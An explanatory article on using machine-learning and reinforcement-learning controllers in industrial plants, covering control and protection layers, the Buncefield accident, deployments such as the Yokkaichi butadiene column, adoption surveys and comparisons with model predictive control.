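# Machine-learning controllers in industrial plant and critical infrastructure: safety obstacles and slow adoption

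## Industrial control systems and the layers that keep a plant safe

A machine-learning controller is a computer program that runs physical equipment using a rule learned from data or by trial and error. Most industrial controllers instead follow a rule that an engineer wrote. The equipment includes distillation columns, heating networks, power grids and waterworks, where a control error can spoil a batch, cut off a town's supply or injure people. Industry has adopted learned controllers slowly, for safety and cost reasons that depend a good deal on how plants already work. Plants already have automatic control, with further systems behind it in case it fails.

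Engineers call the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from office information technology (IT). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts building automation and transport systems as OT, along with factories. Researchers use the term "cyber-physical system" for much the same thing, meaning any system in which software reads sensors and moves actuators in a physical process. An office can restart a frozen server at short notice, but a continuous chemical process often cannot stop without losing production, so its owners plan outages days or weeks ahead.

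### The control loop

In closed-loop control, a sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature or level. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the value it has to hold, and computes a correction. An actuator (a valve, pump, breaker or motor) carries out the correction, the process responds, and the sensor measures again. In open-loop control, the equipment follows fixed settings whatever the result, and in manual mode a person controls the process entirely.

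Take a water tank with a floor area of 10 m². An inlet valve lets water in at a rate u, which the controller can set anywhere between 0 and 2 m³ per minute. Customers draw water out at a rate d, the demand, between 0 and 1 m³ per minute, and the controller has no say in that. If the level is h metres now, then one minute later it is

h′ = h + 0.1(u − d)

The factor is 0.1 because one cubic metre of water spread over the tank's 10 m² floor is 0.1 m deep. The target level is 1.0 m. The safe set is the range of levels the designer has declared acceptable, from 0.2 to 1.8 m. The outlet may draw air below this range, and the tank is close to overflowing above it.

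Real plants have hundreds of such loops. Their cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes, according to Stouffer and colleagues. Some loops are nested, so that one computes the setpoint for another. Nesting matters for learned controllers because a program that moves a valve directly carries quite different risks from one that only suggests a new setpoint to an existing loop.

### From the valve to the head office

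The computer in a control loop is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a stored program for logic, timing, counting and feedback control. In a small installation, a PLC may be the whole control system. Larger installations put many controllers under common supervision, and the industry has two arrangements for this.

A distributed control system (DCS) runs a production site in one location, such as a refinery, a power station or a water treatment works. A supervisory computer sends setpoints to local controllers and reads their data back. Because each controller handles its own part of the process, a single fault does less damage to the whole. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) serves equipment spread over long distances, such as pipelines, water networks, transmission lines and railways. A control centre polls its field sites over radio,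 telephone line or satellite and sends out new setpoints as needed. In one layout that Stouffer and colleagues describe, it polls them every 5 or 60 seconds. At each site, a PLC or a similar device called a remote terminal unit (RTU) controls the local process. The two kinds of system therefore differ mostly in the distances they cover and in how much the centre can do in time. Electricity companies need both, because a DCS runs the power station and a SCADA system matches the station's output to the needs of the grid.

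Operators watch either kind of system through a human-machine interface (HMI), usually a set of screens that show the process's state and alarms and let the operator change setpoints.

The Purdue model sorts this equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, describes levels 0 to 3 separately but combines levels 4 and 5, which LMU's course notes, *OT Security Notes* (2026), keep separate.

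| Level | What belongs there | One device |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices that touch the process | The level sensor on the tank |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that moves the inlet valve |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line, including SCADA and DCS | The operator's HMI screen |
| 3 | Operation of the whole site | The historian, a server that stores past measurements |
| 4 | Business systems of the site | The server for orders, stock and accounts |
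| 5 | The corporate network and its outside connections | The company's internet gateway |

Levels 0 to 3 are OT and the top two are IT, usually with a buffer network between them. CISA finds predictive machine-learning models mostly in levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly in the business levels. Most of its examples in the lower levels are for prediction and advice, such as spotting a failing machine early.

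### PID and model predictive control

At the bottom of the hierarchy the standard method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe as dominant in the work of holding process variables at their setpoints. Let e(t) be the error at time t, meaning the setpoint minus the measurement. The controller's output is

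u(t) = K_p · e(t) + K_i · ∫ e(τ) dτ + K_d · de(t)/dt

where the integral runs from the start up to time t. The first term responds to the present error, the second to its sum over time, and the third to how fast it is changing. An engineer tunes the three gains K_p, K_i and K_d. On the tank, suppose the controller uses only the first term, with a gain of 1, on top of a standing inflow of 0.6: u = 0.6 + (1.0 − h). If demand is 0.8, the level falls until the inflow has also reached 0.8, which happens at 0.8 m, and there it stays, 0.2 m short of the target. The integral term cures this. As long as the level sits below 1.0 m the sum of past errors keeps growing, and it keeps pushing the inflow up until the error is gone.

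Model predictive control (MPC) forecasts the behaviour of a process using an explicit model, which for the tank is the equation for h′. Every minute, the controller searches for the sequence of inflows over, say, the next hour that minimises an objective, such as a combination of distance from the target and the price of pumping. It considers only sequences that keep the inflow between 0 and 2 and the predicted level between 0.2 and 1.8 m. The controller then applies the first inflow of the best sequence, discards the rest, takes a new measurement and repeats the search. If a demand forecast shows a morning peak, MPC can fill the tank beforehand, whereas a PID loop responds only after an error appears. In industry, MPC is the most common form of advanced process control (APC), the layer above the PID loops, and it usually sends them setpoints. According to Bloor and colleagues, MPC requires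 a lot of computation when some choices are on-off or the process is strongly nonlinear, and uncertainty is difficult to include in the problem.

### Control and protection

Both methods are forms of control, which is meant to keep the process where its owner wants it. Protection is meant only to prevent an accident once control has failed, and a good protection system may go years without acting. Plants arrange control and protection in layers.

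The first layer is basic control, the PID loop or MPC that normally keeps the tank near 1.0 m. In the second, an alarm sounds if the level climbs anyway, and an operator has to find the cause and act, perhaps by closing the inlet by hand. The third is the interlock, a fixed rule in the PLC or DCS that forces or blocks an action without waiting for an operator, for example by shutting the inlet whenever the level passes a set height. The fourth is the safety instrumented system (SIS), which has its own sensors, logic and valves and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers design it to a dedicated standard, IEC 61511, and grade its functions by how often they are allowed to fail. (Usage varies, and the glossary in the guide by Stouffer and colleagues gives "safety interlock system" as another name for the SIS.) The last layer is the relief valve,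 which needs neither software nor electricity because a spring holds it shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes the spring. An open water tank has an overflow pipe instead.

The layers add protection only to the extent that they fail independently. Suppose an alarm and a shutdown system each fail one time in ten when the plant needs them. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together one time in a hundred. If both systems read the same gauge, and the gauge sticks one time in twenty, they fail together at least one time in twenty. That is five times as often, even though each system on its own still fails only one time in ten.

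Something close to this happened at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London in December 2005. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official account of the causes, describes a delivery of petrol into Tank 912, which held 6 million litres. At 03:05 the tank's level gauge stuck while petrol was still flowing in. The control room had three alarms set at rising levels, but all three relied on the stuck gauge, so none could sound. Staff routinely worked to these alarms. A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves automatically, but it needed a padlock to hold its check lever in the working position. The installers had not fitted one, apparently because they thought it was only there to deter tampering. Petrol began to spill from the roof vents at 05:37, and the vapour exploded just after 06:01, by which time more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The retaining wall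 around the tank also leaked. Over 40 people were injured, but no one was killed.

The three alarms amounted to one layer of protection, and that layer relied on the same gauge as basic control. The high-level switch was properly independent of the gauge, but it had been neglected and failed for a separate reason. The gauge had already been sticking on and off since a service in August, and neither the site's managers nor the maintenance contractors dealt with the problem effectively.

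*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, the final report of a group that brought together industry, trade unions and the regulator after the accident, contains rules for counting layers of protection. It treats basic control as everything that normally keeps the level right, which can include the operators and the alarms they act on as well as the sensor, the logic and the valve. Under the stricter of two permitted methods, an analyst who starts from a failure of basic control may not count any part of it as protection. Under the other, the analyst may count one layer from basic control, with at most a tenfold cut in risk, but must show that it is sufficiently independent of the original failure. If a gauge breaks, for instance, the usual operator may still be able to respond to an independent high-level alarm. But if the trouble began when the operator failed to stop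 the filling, the analyst may have to leave out that operator's response to a later alarm.

The same document requires the analyst to assume at least one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours (about eleven years) for an ordinary control system, however good its record, unless the owner builds and runs the whole system to the SIS standard. One reason is that small changes to an ordinary system's hardware and software may not routinely get the scrutiny that changes to an SIS do. That concern would seem to apply directly to a controller that its owner retrains from time to time.

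An SIS was once physically separate from the rest of the control system. Some modern designs exchange data or share a vendor's hardware with it, though they must still meet the standard. Such links can also cause needless shutdowns. Stouffer and colleagues list a 2008 case in which a software update on a single computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia reset data on the control system. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in cooling-water reservoir levels and shut the plant down for 48 hours.

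### Learned controllers and reinforcement learning

A learned controller does the job of basic control, or of the optimizing layer just above it, using a rule learned from data or by trial and error. This rule, called a policy, takes what the controller observes and returns an action for every situation, unlike a schedule, which lists actions in advance. In most recent work the policy is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers that are set during training. Some learned controllers copy an existing controller. For example, researchers infer the policy for a crystallization process from the MPC that runs it.

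Reinforcement learning (RL) finds the policy by trial and error, using a state, an action and a reward. The state describes the process at a given moment, which for the tank is the level h. The action is what the controller does, here setting the inflow u. The reward is a number that scores each step, for example zero when the level is exactly 1.0 m and increasingly negative as it moves away. Training runs the process many times, usually in a simulator, and adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards over the whole run. Bloor and colleagues write the same problem with costs to minimize, which only flips the sign. The sum matters because a move that looks good now can do harm later. It is an expected sum because the result of a move may be uncertain. In Bloor and colleagues' toy reactor, turning up the coolant lowers the temperature 90% of the time, and a disturbance leaves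 it unchanged the other 10%.

A designer wants the state to stay in the safe set at every step, with high probability. Constrained RL usually meets its limits only on average, which Bloor and colleagues judge typically insufficient for most engineering systems. A policy that overflows the tank on one day in a hundred could still satisfy a limit on average overflow.

For the tank, suppose RL has produced a policy from simulated runs in which demand ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 m³ per minute. Near the target level it behaves as

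u = 1.6 − h

With demand at 0.6, the level one minute later is h′ = h + 0.1(1.6 − h − 0.6) = 0.9h + 0.1. The level stops changing when h′ = h, which happens at the target, h = 1.0 m. Nearby levels move toward the target because h′ − 1.0 = 0.9(h − 1.0), so each minute removes a tenth of the remaining distance. A level of 1.2 m falls to 1.18 m after one minute and 1.162 m after two, and it covers half the distance to the target in about seven minutes. For any other constant demand d, the level settles at 1.6 − d, which ranges from 1.2 m at the lowest demand in training to 0.8 m at the highest, well inside the safe set.

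This is the proportional controller from the PID example, since 0.6 + (1.0 − h) is the same as 1.6 − h. The engineer's formula holds at every level until the valve reaches its limits, so anyone can calculate what the controller will do at 0.3 m. But the learned policy's formula describes the network only near the target. The network's behavior at 0.3 m, or when demand reaches 1.0, depends on what it learned in training.

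## What learned controllers are allowed to do, and where they run today

The harm a learned controller can do depends on its authority, meaning how far its output travels before a person or another program can stop it. A neural network can overflow a tank if it controls the inlet valve, but not if it only displays a number on the operator's screen. Companies use "industrial AI" for almost any degree of authority, so a claim about how widely industry has adopted it means little unless it specifies the degree.

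### Five degrees of authority

| Degree | What the learned program does | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Estimates or flags something, and proposes no action | Warns that the level gauge may be sticking |
| Advice | Proposes a setpoint or valve position, which an operator may enter | Suggests an inflow of 0.8 m³ per minute |
| Setpoint writing | Changes the target of a conventional loop, which then moves the valve | Raises the target level to 1.2 m before the morning peak |
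| Direct control | Sends the valve or pump its command | Sets the inflow u itself, every minute |
| Safety function | Decides when to force the process into a safe state | Shuts the inlet because it predicts an overflow |

The middle three correspond to products on the market. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes AI that suggests target values to operators, AI that enters target values into existing control loops, and AI that sets the "manipulative variable", the quantity a controller can change, such as how far a valve is open.

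Suppose a fault makes the program issue the worst possible command while nobody is drawing water from the tank. Under direct control, the inlet opens fully, the level rises by 0.2 m a minute, and a tank that started at 1.0 m leaves the safe set after four minutes. If the program can only write setpoints, and the PLC accepts only those from 0.8 to 1.2 m, the worst command leaves a working PID loop holding the tank at 1.2 m, with some overshoot. If the program only advises, nothing happens until an operator enters the value. Engineers can also limit direct control. For example, capping the inflow at 1 m³ per minute would keep the tank in the safe set for eight minutes instead of four.

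When a learned controller fails at any of the four jobs other than a safety function, the alarms, interlocks and safety instrumented system are still in place. If a learned program replaced the safety instrumented system and failed, little protection would remain except a relief valve or an overflow pipe. None of the deployments described below uses a learned controller for a safety function.

Slow adoption here refers to setpoint writing and direct control. Few plants let a learned controller do either, though many use learned models for monitoring and advice. Most large process manufacturers run advanced process control, which has much the same authority as a setpoint-writing network and competes with it for the same work. There are so few published cases of learned controllers with that authority that they can be reviewed almost one by one.

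### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The fullest public account of direct control in a chemical plant concerns a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. ENEOS Materials, whose business belonged to JSR Corporation until April 2022, uses the column to purify butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The other hydrocarbons boil at nearly the same temperature as butadiene, so quality suffers when the liquid level in the column fluctuates. Waste heat and steam supply the column's energy. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports that operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to hold the level while using as much waste heat as they could. In interviews for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff recall trying and failing to automate the valves with the distributed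 control system (DCS) and with advanced process control (APC). Rain or snow could change the air temperature suddenly and upset the column.

Work began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Engineers first built a simulator of the column and trained the controller on it. They then reviewed its behaviour against past operating data, including what it did when problems occurred, and against live data, with veteran operators judging its instructions. If an action was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear, they went back to training. For the next six months the controller only gave advice. Operators read its proposed valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The engineers then let the controller move the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active. "The AI model was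 never the only safety barrier", said Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project at Yokogawa's 2026 conference. Operators could also stop the controller and return to ordinary DCS control.

The controller ran this part of the process for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. A run that short gives little evidence about failures that should happen years apart. The operators were sometimes uneasy. One staff member remembers several calls to his mobile phone asking whether it was all right to stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways the operators had not thought of.

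The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for most of a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it cut steam use and the associated CO2 emissions by 40% compared with manual control, in which a person adjusted the valves every 15 minutes because no automatic controller had worked on them. The figure therefore doesn't show how much a learned controller would save over a well-tuned MPC. It may also cover only part of the column's steam use, since a footnote defines the comparison as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level".

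According to Sakura's 2026 account, the controller has been in routine production for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without any problem related to the model. Staff said in interviews that it keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they would like to get to 2%.

Yokogawa has given differing accounts of whether the control model changed after the shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, the company said the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown, and listed this as evidence of robustness. In the staff interviews, Yokogawa describes a new version of the model, revised with data from ENEOS, that went into use after the shutdown in April 2022. "The same model" may mean only the same design, or the old version may have been able to cope and the new one was simply better. But if Yokogawa did replace the model, the good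 year that followed is stronger evidence that the controller works when engineers maintain it than that it can handle plant changes without their help.

### What is public about FKDPP

The Yokkaichi controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an RL algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. An earlier version without the "factorial" part came from robotics, where it quickly trained robots with many degrees of freedom, according to Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). The first FKDPP paper, *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018), applied the algorithm to a model of a chemical plant. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate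 monomer process* (2020) introduced a close relative that differs mainly in how it computes the kernel.

Dynamic policy programming is the learning rule, and its purpose is to keep learning stable when samples are few. It changes the policy gradually. In simplified form,

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated value of the action)

where η sets the size of the step. Say the tank's controller is choosing between inflows of 0.5 and 0.7 and so far picks each half the time. After one lucky run it estimates that 0.7 is better by 1 unit of reward. With η = 0.5 the odds become e^0.5, or about 1.65 to 1, so it now picks 0.7 about 62% of the time. A rule that always took the best estimate would have switched to 0.7 completely on the strength of a single run. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) belongs to the same family of methods, which restrain each new policy by penalizing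 its distance from the last one.

The kernel is a function that scores how alike two states are. The algorithm estimates the value of an action in a new state from similar states it has already visited, so its estimate at 0.95 m depends much more on what it learned at 0.9 and 1.0 m than on what it learned at 0.3 m. This means it doesn't have to visit every combination of a plant's sensor readings.

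"Factorial" refers to splitting up the action. Ten valves with five positions each have 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, but only 50 individual valve positions. An algorithm that can score the valves separately has far less to learn, but it may miss some of their interactions. Yokkaichi has only two valves, which give 25 combinations against 10 positions, so splitting the action matters much less there than it would across a whole plant.

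Yokogawa's announcements about the Yokkaichi plant do not give the controller's reward function, which Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor behind the algorithm, calls the key to reinforcement learning. He credits the controller's reliability to the process-control knowledge built into its reward. Gopalakrishnan says only that a penalty grows as the process moves away from the desired outcome and that the ambient temperature is among the inputs, which is not enough for an outside engineer to rebuild the controller.

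Yokogawa advertises that FKDPP can learn a control model in 30 trials. That figure covers only the learning. Gopalakrishnan says a typical deployment takes one to two years, presumably spent mostly on the simulator, the reviews and the advisory period. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* says the algorithm learns directly from operating data instead of a ready-made process model. It may be able to do so, but the engineers at Yokkaichi trained it on a simulator.

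In 2019 Yokogawa also tested FKDPP on a training rig similar to the tank example. Water flows through three tanks in turn, and the controller has to hold the level in the lowest. Yokogawa later began selling FKDPP for edge controllers, which are small industrial computers that sit near the equipment (Yokogawa, 2023). OGN News, an oil and gas trade publication, repeats the company's comparison with an auto-tuned PID controller, in which the PID loop took about 30 minutes to settle and FKDPP took about 10. Unlike the earlier baseline, this one is an automatic controller, but the vendor chose and tuned it.

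### The Fadhili gas plant

FKDPP is used for a larger task at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Raw natural gas often contains hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, which an acid gas removal unit washes out with an amine solution. Steam then drives these gases back out so the plant can reuse the solution. Circulating more amine and boiling it harder gives cleaner gas but costs more, so the unit is a natural target for optimization.

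In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP agents, each with its own policy, were controlling the unit "directly and autonomously". The company does not specify which agents move valves and which write setpoints. It introduced the agents in three phases, extending the optimization section by section until they controlled the unit's core process. As at Yokkaichi, the engineers trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions stayed in place.

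The initial results are a 10 to 15% reduction in amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity, and far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa doesn't give a baseline, and a 10% saving would mean something different depending on whether the agents replaced operators, PID loops with fixed setpoints or an older APC system. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the results were announced, and IoT Analytics' *State of digital in process manufacturing* (2026) still gave the initial figures the following May.

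Nobody outside the companies involved seems to have published measurements from either plant. Gopalakrishnan says the customer calculated the 40% saving at Yokkaichi. The claim that the 2022 run was a world first comes from a survey by Yokogawa. For the same claim about the formal adoption in 2023, the company cites a search of public sources by IoT Analytics, a market research firm. Such a search would miss any similar controller that had not been publicly announced.

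### Cooling data centres and buildings

Google (2016) reported that machine learning from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. That system gave recommendations, but *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) announced that the companies had moved to autonomous control. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), every five minutes the autonomous system collects data from thousands of sensors, uses neural networks to predict the effects of various cooling actions, and picks the ones that should use the least energy within its safety constraints.

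Sources disagree on whether this counts as reinforcement learning (RL). MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) calls it that, and so does the power-systems review. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not, unless a public primary source shows that the controller uses RL rather than predictive control. The doubt seems reasonable, because a predictive network combined with a search for the action with the best predicted result looks much like model predictive control with a learned model in place of the engineer's equations.

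The savings from autonomous control grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later, according to figures that the technology site 9to5Google reproduced from the company's announcement. The figures compare energy used per unit of cooling with the same sites' history before AI control. Dividing by the amount of cooling removes some of the effect of busier servers, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the controller's effect from those of the weather or other improvements made in the meantime. Operators could leave AI mode at any time, which returned control to the site's ordinary rules.

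DeepMind and Google ran a better-designed test with Trane, a building-management company, on two sites that Google did not own. According to the economics survey, each action consists of twelve setpoints plus on-off switches for equipment, so most of the controller's authority was setpoint writing. The controller first eliminates some candidate actions, then picks the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use, and occasionally tries one it is unsure about to learn from the result. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% at a university campus and 13% at a mixed-use commercial building. Both figures come from live A/B tests, which compare the learned controller with the conventional one on the same plant, so weather and occupancy distort them less than they would a comparison with past years. The people who built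 and sold the systems still did the measuring. It may be significant that these savings are a third or less of Google's best-known figure, although a commercial building is also harder to control than a data centre because its demand shifts with the number of people inside.

The same survey describes the Trane work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. Others have since taken up the idea. For example, the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute have launched an RL system that manages heating and cooling at sites where cooling equipment uses about 40% of the energy. Google's 40% figure is still the industry's best-known benchmark for savings after ten years. *AI cooling optimization* (2026), an independent assessment by Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, warns that the double-digit savings figures in circulation are not always comparable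 and may be a poor guide to what operators could save at their own sites.

### Plasma in tokamaks

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields to produce fusion energy. Instabilities in the plasma can grow within milliseconds, so a learned controller has to act without an operator approving each move. Conventional magnetic control first reconstructs the plasma's shape from magnetic readings and then corrects that shape. Degrave and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, instead used RL to train a network that turns the raw magnetic readings straight into control commands. They published the work in *Nature* in 2022, with experiments on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne.

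Other groups followed. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies the approach to DIII-D, a larger American machine, with a controller trained in a simulator and fitted into the existing plasma control system. The group has since published a demonstration. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites that demonstration, reinforcement-learning work for EAST and HL-3 in China and KSTAR in South Korea, and a 2024 paper in *Nature* on avoiding tearing instabilities, which disrupt the magnetic field that holds the plasma. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) appeared in August. Some of the work in this field has been done only in simulation. For example, another 2026 paper on the EXL-50U uses a simulated environment calibrated to experiments.

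These results are easier to trust than a vendor's percentage, because the researchers publish their methods and separate groups have applied the idea to several machines. However, they transfer less well to a chemical plant, even though the control is fast. A tokamak runs in pulses, often only seconds long, and the researchers can examine the controller and replace it before the next pulse. A failed pulse ruins an experiment and sometimes damages the machine, but it doesn't interrupt supply to a customer. The column at Yokkaichi has to run for months while its feed, its equipment and the weather change.

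### How common closed-loop AI is

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure the share of plants in which a learned controller writes setpoints or moves valves. The closest for the process industries is IoT Analytics' survey of 120 senior people at process manufacturers in seven industries. Of these, 78% had deployed APC, and 38% were exploring AI optimization, a broad category that need not involve closed-loop control. The firm's analysts conclude that deployment of AI "currently remains low".

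Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026* comes closer to distinguishing systems by how much authority they have. In its survey of more than 140 manufacturers, 42% used machine learning or deep learning in some form, and 18% used "physical AI / closed-loop systems", a category that includes robots as well as process controllers. For all types of AI combined, companies had scaled only about one in five use cases consistently across their sites.

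ARC Advisory Group, which studies industrial automation, reached a similar figure using a different method. Masson's *Industrial AI has transitioned to the 'application phase'* sorts the companies in ARC's survey into 12.9% that deploy "autonomous optimization loops", 55.3% that mostly have chatbots and document summaries, and 31.8% that lag behind both. Masson doesn't say how many of the optimization loops use a learned policy, or how many act on a physical process.

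Some published figures are much higher. Schneider Electric surveyed 400 energy and chemicals executives and put the average company at level 3.52 out of 5 on ARC's scale of autonomy, Chemical Processing reports. But a company can score well without machine learning, because a plant reaches level 2 with PID loops and level 3 with automation that corrects defined faults within programmed limits. The notes to Schneider Electric's *Global study shows energy industry ramping up investment in autonomous operations* also show that the executives rated their own companies. In the same survey, 8% of British organizations claimed full autonomy, which Automation Magazine presents as the lowest share of any country. If such claims were accurate, more than 8% of organizations in every other country surveyed would run plants that need almost no people, which is hard to believe.

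Deloitte's figures show how much a survey's wording can affect reported adoption. IMPO's *5 Things Manufacturers Need to Know About Physical AI as Adoption Climbs* quotes a separate Deloitte report, which found that 72% of energy, resources and industrial companies use physical AI "to some extent", four times the 18% in the manufacturing survey. The samples differ, but "to some extent" can include a single trial.

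Even in monitoring, broad deployment of AI lags behind interest. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026), a security vendor's summary of a survey it co-sponsored, reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, testing or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, but only 7.9% had deployed it for more than one security function.

The 12.9% and 18% figures are the most useful available for closed-loop control, but both probably overstate the use of learned controllers because they include robots and perhaps conventional optimizers. The true share in process plants is likely to be well below either figure. Nearly four in five manufacturers in that industry already have advanced process control (APC).

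## What a learned controller adds to conventional control

A learned controller in a process plant usually has to compete with a controller that already works. According to the economic explanation of slow adoption, PID and MPC already perform well enough that many loops have little left to gain, and pursuing that gain costs money for engineering, approval and upkeep. A sensible operator would therefore wait even if the learned controller were perfectly safe.

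The tank fits this explanation. At the highest demand in its training, the learned policy leaves the level 0.2 m short of the target, an error that an ordinary PID loop removes without training. The same weakness appears in larger problems. Bloor and colleagues note that standard RL formulations do not inherently provide offset-free tracking, in which the process settles exactly at its setpoint. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) reports such offsets in policies trained on past data from a simulated polymer reactor.

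### How much conventional control already does

*Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) repeats a common estimate that over 95% of loops in process control use PID. PID also came first when the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC, 2019) asked members of its industry committee to rate the impact of various control technologies.

Although PID dominates, the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019) describes its impact as mainly technical and says a significant economic gain usually requires advanced control above the PID loops, most successfully MPC. One major vendor alone has reported more than 1,000 MPC installations. Durkin and colleagues cite a polyethylene producer that combined MPC with real-time optimization, shortened its changeovers between products by 25 to 50% and raised throughput by 7%. A learned controller added to such a plant later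 can provide only the gains that remain.

MPC does not suit every loop. According to Control Global's *Keys to successful process control technologies*, it can potentially replace PID in continuous operation if the loop needs a PID gain below ten, does not have to run more than once a second, and can stay safe without derivative action against unmeasured disturbances. The temperature loops of many liquid reactors do not meet these conditions because they need what PID does well, so they are not an obvious place to use a learned controller either.

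### How RL differs from PID and MPC

*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the strengths of MPC and RL as nearly complementary. PID is simpler than both.

| | PID | MPC | RL policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None | An explicit model, in use at every step | None in operation, but usually a simulator for training |
| Limits on the process | Outside the rule, in alarms and interlocks | Inside the optimization, as reliable as the model | Usually a penalty in the reward |
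| Computing in operation | A line of arithmetic | An optimization at every step | One pass through a network |
| Setting up | Tuning three gains, and retuning them if the process changes | Building and fitting a model, weighting the objective | Designing a reward, training, and often retraining if the goal or operating range changes |
| Inspection | An engineer can read the formula | An engineer can read the model, the limits and the predicted path | The network's weights have no separate physical meaning |

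RL does without a model mostly once the policy is finished, and many successful applications used a simulator for training. The simulator can be slow and contain if-then rules and sudden jumps, because it doesn't have to run once the policy is in service. MPC, by contrast, needs a model simple enough to optimize over every time the controller acts.

MPC's largest advantage is in handling limits. If the tank's owner lowers the maximum level from 1.8 to 1.5 m, an engineer changes one number in the MPC, while the RL policy may need a new reward and retraining. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated processes for testing controllers, includes a reactor whose temperature must stay between 321 and 327 K. An RL policy with no penalty for leaving that range had a violation rate of 7.27%. Adding a penalty cut the rate to 0.03%, and an MPC with a perfect model had no violations. The paper defines the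 rate as a share of whole runs, but 50 runs cannot produce 0.03%. The numbers fit a share of time steps, since 50 runs of 60 steps make 3,000 steps, and one of those is 0.03%. If that reading is right, one of the 50 runs with the penalty still broke the limit, for about 25 seconds. That may be tolerable if the limit protects product quality, but not if it protects the vessel.

RL has an advantage in computing time because a network takes a predictable time to evaluate, whereas a nonlinear MPC often has no upper bound on its solving time and may fail to find even a workable answer. This advantage matters less for linear problems such as the tank, which solvers handle quickly and reliably.

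### Head-to-head results

*To Learn or Not to Learn* (Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2026) points out that researchers often publish reinforcement learning (RL) controllers without comparing them with a model-based controller. Reiter and colleagues find that when the model is good, most authors who make the comparison report that model predictive control (MPC) performs better. MPC's cost was less than 4% lower than RL's in studies of a power system and a thermal energy system, and 16% lower in a study of building temperature.

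Schulte and colleagues ran one of the fairer comparisons of MPC and RL, entirely in simulation. They tuned the MPC and two RL algorithms systematically and trained each RL algorithm five times. They also devised a test to predict, before any training, whether RL is worth trying. The test first compares an ordinary MPC with one that receives all future disturbances in advance. If the ordinary controller's cost is 100 and the informed one's is 80, the "knowledge advantage" is 1 − 80/100 = 0.2. The actual test averages this over many runs. A value near zero means better knowledge of the process would hardly help.

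If the advantage is large, the test checks whether the model's errors depend on the preceding state and action, and scores this "learnability" from 0 to 1. In the tank example, an inlet valve that delivers less than its setting whenever the tank is nearly full causes errors with a pattern to learn. Demand that jumps at random every minute would also hurt the controller, but the jumps have no such pattern.

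| Simulated task, and what the model leaves out | Knowledge advantage | Learnability | Cost with MPC | Cost with the better RL algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart, noise in velocity | 0.11 | Not needed | 101.4 | 103.5 |
| Pole on a cart, noise in all four states | 0.88 | 0.00 | 88.0 | 93.3 |
| Pole on a cart, friction and an uneven track | 0.98 | 0.98 | 104.2 | 96.3 |
| Chemical reactor, inaccurate reaction rates | 0.003 | Not needed | 1332.1 | 1345.5 |
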